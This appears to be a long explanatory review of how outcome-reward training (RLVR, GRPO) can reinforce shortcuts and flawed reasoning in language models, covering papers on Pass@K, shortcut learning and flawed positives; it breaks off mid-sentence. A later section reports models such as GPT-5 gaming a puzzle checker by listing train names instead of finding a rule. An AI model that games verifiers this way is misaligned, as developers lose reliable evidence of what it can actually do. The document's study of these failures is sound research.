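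In some tasks the model doesn't need its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model could learn many puzzle tasks by answering directly. On tasks like these, RLVR can raise accuracy without shaping the written reasoning at all, because a rollout with sound reasoning is about as likely to be right as one with nonsense.

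Wen and colleagues acknowledge that b can also exceed a. A model may have learned false beliefs or biases in its original training that happen to lead to correct answers, and GRPO would then reinforce them. They suspect this is why R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model trained with rewards for correct answers, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages.

The algebra works the same way whatever "sound" means. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues replaced "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short". Long rollouts are right more often on average, so the same proof predicts that responses will grow longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. GRPO favours whatever correlates with correct answers, so it favours sound reasoning only when sound reasoning correlates with them more strongly than the alternatives do.

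### A shortcut among the guesses

Putting all unsound reasoning into one class can hide a kind that very often produces right answers. Suppose some unsound rollouts are blind guesses and others use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data through a feature unconnected to what makes them right. Wen and colleagues do not separate the two. The calculation below extends theirs to do so, using invented numbers.

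Sound attempts make up 0.3 of the rollouts and have a hit rate of 0.7. Guesses make up 0.6 and have a hit rate of 0.1. The shortcut makes up only 0.1, but its hit rate on the training questions is 0.95. The mean reward is 0.21 + 0.06 + 0.095 = 0.365, and s is about 0.48.

Suppose each round of training keeps only the rewarded rollouts, and the model then uses each habit as often as it appears among them. A habit's new share is its old share times its hit rate, divided by the mean reward. After one round, for example, sound reasoning goes from 30% to 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.365, or 58%.

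| Habit | Share at start | Hit rate | Advantage at start | Share after 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound attempt | 30% | 0.70 | +0.70 | 60% | 47% | 12% |
| Blind guess | 60% | 0.10 | −0.55 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 0.95 | +1.22 | 37% | 53% | 88% |

At the start, the theorem's condition holds. Sound rollouts are right 70% of the time and unsound ones only 22% of the time, so sound reasoning becomes more common, as predicted. But the guesses soon disappear, and the remaining unsound rollouts are mostly shortcuts. After two rounds, unsound rollouts are right 90% of the time, so the condition fails and sound reasoning starts to decline. Accuracy rises throughout, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss this decline.

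Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training as the model drops its false associations. That is reasonable for associations that often lead to wrong answers, but in this example b rises because training removes only the unsound habits that produce wrong answers.

Real updates are much smaller than these rounds, and they also depend on how common a habit already is. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected change in the score a model uses to calculate an action's probability. When the average advantage is zero, as it is in GRPO, the change is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. In the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 for sound attempts and 0.1 × 1.22 = 0.12 for the shortcut. Sound reasoning gains more at first because the model uses it more often. But once the mean reward passes 0.7, a sound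 attempt earns less than average, so its advantage turns negative while the shortcut's stays positive.

Yao and colleagues simulated a similar contest among three actions: a common one that earned a reward, a rare one that earned a larger reward, and one that earned nothing. At first, the common action became more frequent and the unrewarded one less frequent, while the rare action hardly changed. The rare action began to displace the common one only after the common one had nearly taken over. Yao and colleagues regard this as good news because long training could bring out a rare and better way of reasoning. It could also bring out a rare shortcut, since a larger reward doesn't show that the reasoning is better.

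Training will not necessarily favour the shortcut. The example keeps the hit rates fixed, but a model that practises derivations will probably make fewer slips, and training would favour sound attempts if they became right more than 95% of the time. The model might also use the shortcut too rarely for training to reinforce it. If 10% of attempts use it, a group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of containing no shortcut.

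When two habits both always give the right answer, the reward cannot distinguish them. Rad and colleagues calculate that plain GRPO then favours whichever was more common at the start, because the model samples and so reinforces it more often. Suppose a model trains only on 16/64, and at first strikes out the sixes in 60% of its rollouts and divides properly in the other 40%. It would move towards always striking them out. Real training narrows a model's habits but leaves more than one. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped rollouts on 50 training questions by the structure of their reasoning, and found that RLVR had compressed them into a few rigid patterns.

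### Credit for every step

So far each rollout has counted as a single choice, but a rollout contains many steps, which all share its advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a rollout that succeeds because of one correct step in the middle. The update reinforces that step, the introduction and the filler equally. When a rollout fails, the update penalises every step equally, including the correct ones. *TACO* (2026), which concerns models that use software tools, points out that GRPO penalises a correct first tool call if a later call makes the answer wrong.

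Much of this also averages out. Suppose a model restates the question in a random half of its rollouts, and this has no effect on the answer. The restatement will appear at the same rate in right and wrong rollouts, so the increases and decreases in its probability will cancel over a long run of training. If a step makes a correct answer less likely, its probability will fall more than it rises. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats shared credit as noise. The update to a token combines its own contribution with those of all the other tokens, and in a long rollout the others can matter far more.

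An outcome reward removes a false step only if the step makes correct answers less likely. It doesn't correct a false statement that the model goes on to ignore, or two errors that always cancel. Once all the rollouts for a question end in the right answer, that question produces no further updates, and even a serious error in the reasoning remains.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO wrote Python code for a problem about complex numbers. The code failed with a type error, and so did a revised version. The model eventually switched to algebra and reached the correct answer, 21. In training, GRPO would raise the probability of that whole rollout, including the failed code. Yao and colleagues also trained a model only on rollouts with below-average rewards, so that no step was reinforced for being part of a success, and found that it wrote less faulty code. They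 illustrate this with a few cases rather than a count, so it is only suggestive evidence that sharing credit across all steps caused the faulty code.

### Counting only soundly reasoned answers

To test whether outcome rewards improve reasoning, Wen and colleagues needed to measure more than correct answers. A common measure is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K rollouts has the right answer. It shows what a model can do with many attempts, but more attempts also make it more likely that the model guesses correctly. Answers to AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone picking numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries.

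Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K rollouts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) People could not read that many rollouts, so a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked the reasoning for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps. It checked every rollout three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required the reasoning to pass at least one check, at least two, or all three.

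DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of the base model Qwen2.5-32B, trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems the base model could not have memorised because they came out after its training data was collected.

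Pass@K had been counting correct answers that the base model reached by luck. In one problem, about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola and their diagonals crossing at the origin, the model assumed that every such rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point somewhere other than the origin. It still reached the correct answer, 480.

The results were weaker on other tests. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning, given enough attempts. The trained model was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, perhaps because it was trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

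The comparison depends on the judge. If it wrongly approved flawed reasoning 20% of the time and its three checks were independent, all three would approve only 0.8% of flawed rollouts. But the same model reading the same text will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the actual rate would be higher. The judge also counted missing steps as errors, so some of the gap may come from the base model leaving out steps that it got right. Wen and colleagues checked many of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with the critical errors it found. They also mention that training may instead have taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge can find no fault.

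Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that relied less on the judge. They took rollouts from different stages of RLVR and trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate them. Copies trained on later rollouts scored higher on AIME, and those trained on the finished model's rollouts roughly matched its single-attempt accuracy. Later rollouts were better training data even when the judge had found errors in them. This supports the view that reasoning improved during training, and suggests that many of the remaining errors did little harm. But not all of the reasoning became sound. For the median training question among those the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of correct rollouts.

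### New reasoning or more of the same?

Wen and colleagues were responding to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR makes good rollouts more frequent but adds no reasoning that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but base models solved more when given many. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

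Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses. For problems that the models seldom solved, they read all the rollouts with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, they found sound solutions for five out of six problems, after setting aside one unclear case. The programming results were consistent with this, and it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by guessing. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain all their findings, though the AIME sample is small.

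The trained model's responses also resembled those that the base model was already likely to write, but this was measured on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned by imitating a stronger one could solve problems that its base model could not.

In programming, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that a model trained first by imitation and then with RLVR kept its lead over its pre-RLVR version on most editions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 1,024 attempts. But when they tested a similarly trained model on mathematics, the lead disappeared at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. Whether RLVR extends what a model can do seems to depend on the starting model and the tasks used in training.

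The theorem is itself about re-weighting: it shows that p, the share of sound rollouts, will grow, but if p is zero there is no sound rollout to reward. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their model, where a way of reasoning that starts with zero probability can never appear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR mainly re-weights rollouts unless something from outside helps the model explore. The two camps therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about whether a model "already has" a solution that it produces once in thousands of attempts.

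Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can have learned something new even if its Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right, falls. If one attempt in eight at a question is right, Pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that question can barely raise it, but still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In one of their runs, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

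When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on questions where all eight rollouts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. This is good evidence that training produces some gains despite the overall decline, but not that those gains come from new reasoning. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. Yuan and colleagues also scored only final answers, so some of the newly solved problems may be new lucky guesses.

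In Yao and colleagues' results, the effect of GRPO on Pass@256 depends on the test. After GRPO, their model's score was unchanged on AIME 2025 and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems out of thirty. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it fell from 100% to 90.6%. This drop may not mean that the model lost ability. With 256 attempts at each ten-option question, random guessing would give a near-perfect score, so a model that had stopped guessing would do worse.

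Re-weighting can also have large effects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a twenty-step solution about once in 87 attempts. At 95% per step, it will do so about once in three. The model can now regularly solve problems it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

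Later work in 2026 has mostly supported a moderate version of Yue and colleagues' view. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that gains in success on a single attempt come with lower success over many attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal signals for arithmetic errors and concluded that RLVR had changed what the models wrote without reshaping those signals. If training mostly selects among habits that a model already has, it selects among bad habits too. Training will not spread a shortcut that the model never tries, but the base model may have learned many shortcuts from its original training text, and the training questions determine which of them are rewarded.

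## Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut relies on a feature unrelated to why an answer is right, so a model that uses one can do very well in training and then fail on cases that lack the feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many apparently separate failures of neural networks were of this kind.

In the simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by their position rather than their appearance.

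### How a network learns a shortcut

The process starts with a correlation in the data. In the star pictures, position and shape always went together, so each predicted the label perfectly. Such correlations also arise without anyone planning them. Most photographs of cows show grass, and networks trained on them have failed to recognise cows on beaches.

Training then reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Sorting by position and sorting by shape give the same output for every training picture, so both have the same loss. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that in language models, too, the updates cannot separate what made a task learnable from what only correlated with it.

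If two rules have equal loss, a network tends to learn the easier one, and which one is easier depends partly on the network's design. The star network was fully connected, with a separate connection for every pixel, which makes position easy to use. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over a picture, could not have learned this shortcut. Once an easy rule predicts the labels well, little loss remains, so further training barely changes the network.

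Developers usually test a network on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. Those examples share the correlation, so a network that relies on a shortcut still passes. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the standard statistical guarantees cover only new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision.

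Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut to particular components of a language model. They used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for predicting whether a review was favourable. Certain attention heads, which pass information between words, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a prediction before it had processed the whole review.

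### The Covid X-rays

In 2020 several teams reported that neural networks could detect Covid in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data had made the task too easy, and assembled a similar data set to test this. Its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, and its 408 positive images came from an online collection of pictures from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

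DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their network scored 0.992 on held-back images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, losing about half of its advantage over chance. They also trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because all of these came from one region. It scored 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the first data set. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, which left differences the network could use as shortcuts.

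To see what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive image and a negative one. In the negative image, the swap moved the network's odds from about a million to one against Covid to about even. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also sharply raised the network's score for Covid. Each edit changed the output more than at least 99% of 1,000 random patches of the same size did.

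DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. One was that complex networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals. Another was that the positive images collected online might have shown more visible disease than the Spanish ones, which were labelled using laboratory tests. The drop persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it.

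Testing at a new hospital does not detect every shortcut. In both data sets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, which may explain some of the remaining performance. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of Covid. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the data sets themselves. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals.

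### Different models with the same score

A developer cannot tell from a high test score alone which rule the model used. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary photographs the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones, so a developer who got one of the classifiers that handled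 pixelation better would have been lucky.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the model that does best on the training data has to use the unwanted feature. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, perhaps sometimes because of information the photograph did not show. A network that used the ink was therefore more accurate than one that ignored it, so retraining with another random seed would not have helped.

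With outcome rewards, underspecification means that a sound method and a shortcut are right equally often, and structural failure means that the shortcut is right more often. The star pictures were a case of underspecification. The Spanish X-rays were probably closer to structural failure, because a patient can test positive for Covid without visible signs in the lungs, whereas a difference between sources is present in every image.

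### Planted shortcuts in language models

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open language models on multiple-choice questions that contained a planted shortcut. The tag "(Reward: 5)" followed the right option in each training question, and "(Reward: 0)" followed every wrong one. They trained the models to reproduce the correct letter instead of using reinforcement learning, but the training signal still depended only on the answer, as an outcome reward does.

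At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high tag to a wrong option. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, while models trained without tags chose it only 12–16% of the time. The result was much the same when the training tag used the made-up word "Florp" instead of "Reward", so the models did not need a meaningful word to learn to follow the tag. The two models told to ignore the tags still followed the misplaced tag on 97% and 100% of questions.

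Without the tag, the models still answered 72–78% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, but their accuracy on multiple-choice school mathematics problems fell to 32–41%, compared with 81–87% for models whose training tag had marked the right option only half the time. Jia and Wu could not say whether the type of task caused the gap between tasks, because the tags and the training settings also differed. A developer who tested only without tags would have noticed the problem in mathematics and missed it on CommonsenseQA, where the models could often answer the question themselves but followed a tag whenever there was one.

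In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut during reinforcement learning with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions, which typically call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which typically call for code. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index label before every factual question. After training, they put the same tag before school mathematics problems, for which a web search is no use. The model's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who looked only at final answers would hardly have noticed the shortcut.

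Searching was a sensible response to the tagged questions in training. "Search when the question is factual" and "search when the tag is there" described the same behaviour until the tag appeared on a mathematics problem. This is the generality problem again, because the rewarded method fitted both descriptions and the developers wanted the model to learn only the first.

The shortcut did not always form. With a different cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, the model's search rate on harder mathematics problems rose by 21.7 percentage points when the cue had always appeared with factual questions in training, by 11.7 points when it had done so 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Tags that suggested programming, which the researchers put on the mathematics problems, did not clearly lead the model to run code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because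 the model barely improved at mathematics during training and so had no successful habit to associate with the tags. They ran each experiment only once, so the threshold between 70% and 80% may not be exact.

A shortcut can also make training look more successful than it is. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used each mathematics problem's answer as its problem number during RLVR. The model's reward rose above that of a model trained on clean problems, but it failed when the number was missing or misleading. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods and found that stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made models worse.

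### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, took a shortcut on puzzles about trains. Some trains head east and others west, and the model has to find a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests the answer only on the trains in the puzzle will accept the list.

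To expose these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and left everything else unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, gave answers that failed this test, while the models without RLVR never did. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at its lowest reasoning effort and 84 at its highest. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two copies of one base model. The copy trained with the ordinary checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the copy whose checker renamed the objects first did not.

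Ordinary fine-tuning data can also teach a habit by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined why Tülu 3, the model from the paper that named RLVR, tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. The phrase was in the fine-tuning examples for such problems, and models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it. The habit is harmless, but it shows how closely a model can tie its behaviour to an incidental feature of the questions.

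### How easily the answer could have been false

A shortcut gives correct answers as long as the correlation holds. Those answers are less safe the more easily the model could have met a case where the correlation fails. A diagnosis based on the source of the image could hardly have been wrong within the first X-ray data set, but it could easily have been wrong in Valencia, even for the patients the network diagnosed correctly.

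Vandenburgh suggests testing for this by changing the object the model has to identify and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a model correctly labels a gull photographed over water but would also label a warbler over the same water "gull". Its first answer was then unsafe, even if that label is nearly always right because warblers are seldom found there. He acknowledges that this judgment is complicated because animals and their surroundings are not independent. If warblers almost never go near water, it is debatable whether the model could *easily* have been shown one there.

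The same doubt applies to Jia and Wu's misplaced tags, which are a diagnostic test. Jia and Wu do not claim that tags would move like this in ordinary use. A tag is much more likely to be missing than misplaced. The mathematics models failed on most questions without the tag, so their problem seems more urgent.

### What makes a feature the wrong one?

Every statistical learner relies on correlations, including one that diagnoses Covid from how the lungs look. Calling some correlations shortcuts therefore requires a reason to object to those in particular.

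The reason might be causal, since Covid changes the lungs but not the marker on the X-ray. However, surgical ink is also causally connected to cancer, because doctors draw it around lesions that look cancerous to them. Age is another difficult case. In a 2021 article from the Allen School, the computer science school at the University of Washington, DeGrave imagines a network that judges from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have Covid, which is more common in older patients. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor who already knows the patient's age would learn nothing from it, and might unknowingly count age twice.

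Perhaps the problem with shortcuts is instead that they are unstable. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, define shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. This definition covers the ink, which would be missing if the network saw the patient before the doctor did. But legitimate evidence can be unstable too. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of Covid lost their predictive value as the virus mutated, and nobody would say that doctors who had relied on those symptoms were taking a shortcut. And some unwanted features, such as the positioning of patients in the X-rays, are fairly stable.

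Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which suggests that a feature is wrong only relative to our purposes. Work on hints gives this some support. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four ways of training models to give the same answer with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. This is a good result if the hints come from people who know no more than the model, but if they come from experts, the model has lost a useful source of evidence.

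A developer's purposes determine which hospitals, users or questions matter, but whether a feature keeps predicting the right answer there is a matter of fact. The most useful standard for a developer is therefore to count a correlation as spurious if it is unstable across the cases the model is meant to handle. Causal knowledge is still valuable because nobody can test every hospital, and knowing why a feature predicts the answer is often the best way to tell where it will stop doing so. Grote and colleagues warn that this knowledge is often incomplete, which can make it hard to tell a spurious correlation from a meaningful one.

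Jia and Wu's tag is a hard case for any of these standards. It marked the right option in every one of thousands of training questions, so a person with the same experience would have had good grounds to trust it. But a person who could work out the answer would begin to doubt the tag after seeing it on a plainly wrong option. The models almost always chose the tagged option, although they could answer about three-quarters of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly without the tag.

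## Correct answers from faulty or unused reasoning

Researchers can expose a lucky answer by changing the question, as Jia and Wu did when they moved the tag, or by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sometimes the reasoning contains a mistake but the answer is still right. In other cases the reasoning looks fine, but the answer does not depend on it.

### Six kinds of flawed positive

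In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an outcome reward and collected four of its responses to each of 170 mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then checked the responses and refined the list, which has six categories.

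| Kind of flaw | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; in fact x is 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
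| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the question asks for the largest area, and the largest triangle happens to be equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

One response can contain several of these flaws. One problem was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive whole numbers n. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it (a miracle step). It checked this pair only for n = 1 and assumed it worked for every n (an overgeneralization). While arguing that no other pair would work, it also miscalculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this did not affect the answer.

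### Which flaws make an answer lucky?

As in the case of the speaker who miscounted his audience, an invalid step does not necessarily make a correct answer lucky. The test is method-relative safety, meaning whether the same reasoning would also give correct answers to similar questions.

Numerical coincidences clearly fail this test. Striking out shared digits almost never works on other fractions. In another of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model calculates a probability as 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way.

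Outcome irrelevance is often harmless. A model that gets the sign of x wrong still answers correctly when the question asks only for the absolute value. But Mang and colleagues also use the term for errors that cancel out, and a correct answer reached that way is lucky. *ContextRL* describes a model that had to count the horses in a photograph. It missed one on the far left, counted one that wasn't there in the lower right corner, and correctly answered four.

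Ignoring a precondition is harmless if the precondition nearly always holds. Dividing both sides of an equation by x works when x cannot be 0, but it loses the solution x = 0 of x² = 2x. How lucky a correct answer was depends on how many similar questions have such an exception.

Overgeneralizing from a few cases and assuming that a figure is symmetrical are harder to classify. Both give the model some grounds for its answer, and both probably work well on competition problems, because the people who write them like neat patterns and symmetry. But they can still fail badly. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but not for 40. Even if a habit resembles mathematical reasoning, it is a shortcut if it succeeds mainly because of how people write test problems.

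With a miracle step, the text does not show where the answer came from, so it cannot settle whether the answer was lucky.

Of the 131 flaws in the table, 49 are neglected preconditions or cases of outcome irrelevance, the two kinds that are most often harmless, and only 22 are numerical coincidences. The number of flawed positives is therefore a poor estimate of the number of lucky answers, and probably too high.

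### Answers without any reasoning

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first and searched for its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for those where its reasoning had other flaws.

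Mang and colleagues think memorization is an important part of the explanation. The model's original training text may have included some of these problems with their answers. When a derivation goes wrong, the model can then give the memorized answer.

They also give reasons to doubt other explanations. Even with reasoning, the model solved fewer than 20% of the hardest problems on a single attempt, so these problems were not simple. The answers were also hard to guess. On AIME, 64 random picks would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Many answers in the OlympiadBench problem set are formulas, yet the model did about as well on those.

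The experiment does not show that the model remembered the answers, though. For one AIME problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between miracle steps and memorization.

If the model did remember an answer, it may have been no luckier than a child who answers from memorised times tables. But remembering doesn't help with new problems, so a developer who wants a model that can solve them has little reason to reinforce remembering.

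### Leading models in 2025

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 difficult questions. They chose questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model answered each question once, and human annotators checked the reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | With flawed reasoning | Share flawed |
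|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These questions had already produced right answers through bad reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions would probably be lower. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high because its written reasoning was so brief that its solutions were hard to assess.

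The errors that Mang and colleagues describe are mostly lapses in rigour. On a question about the 2023rd row of a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude calculated some values, noticed that one of them recurred, and claimed without proof that the whole sequence repeated. On a geometry question, all four models overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. A student would lose exam marks for mistakes like these, but they are far from blind guesses.

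### How often does flawed reasoning reach the right answer?

Flawed positives are also common on questions not selected for this kind of difficulty. Annotators checked 403 correct answers from Mang and colleagues' outcome-trained model and found flaws in 152 (38%). *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three other models on a large set of mathematics problems. The judge, the model Qwen3-32B, flagged 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts as flawed.

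Such figures depend on the denominator. *ContextRL* reports 20,600 flawed positives among about 230,000 rollouts in one run of reinforcement learning on questions about images. That is 8.9% of all rollouts, but about 15% of those with correct answers. The count is conservative because it includes only rollouts that two judge models both rejected. People checked 1,000 of these and confirmed that 95.8% were flawed.

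How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning also depends on the type of question. Ding and colleagues read 20 correct answers from each of three tests, all produced by a larger model trained with outcome rewards. They found flawed reasoning in four answers from AIME 2024, one from AIME 2025 and ten from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These samples are small, but the judge model's ratings showed a similar pattern, with flawed reasoning in 15.5%, 10.9% and 45.7% of correct answers, respectively.

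Flawed positives also accumulate when a model has many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, Mang and colleagues' model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of AIME 2024 problems, but it produced a solution that Gemini accepted as sound on only 26.7%.

Training on correct answers reached through flawed reasoning seems to do some harm, though not much. *ContextRL* fine-tuned copies of one model on sets of 50,000 rollouts with correct answers, varying the share with flawed reasoning. Raising that share from zero to 30% lowered the model's score from 63.1% to 61.3% on one visual mathematics test and from 78.6% to 77.0% on another. It made almost no difference on a test of high-resolution images. The copies were trained by imitation, so the experiment does not show what happens when a reward reinforces the same flaws over a long run.

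### A share that should have fallen

Ding and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. This is probably still a share of correct rollouts, though they do not restate that. They describe pretrained models like this one as starting from near-zero performance, and flawed positives cannot make up 30% of all rollouts when fewer than 30% are correct.

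A constant share is surprising if sound reasoning was spreading, as Wen and colleagues would expect. With p for the share of sound rollouts, and a and b for the hit rates of sound and unsound ones:

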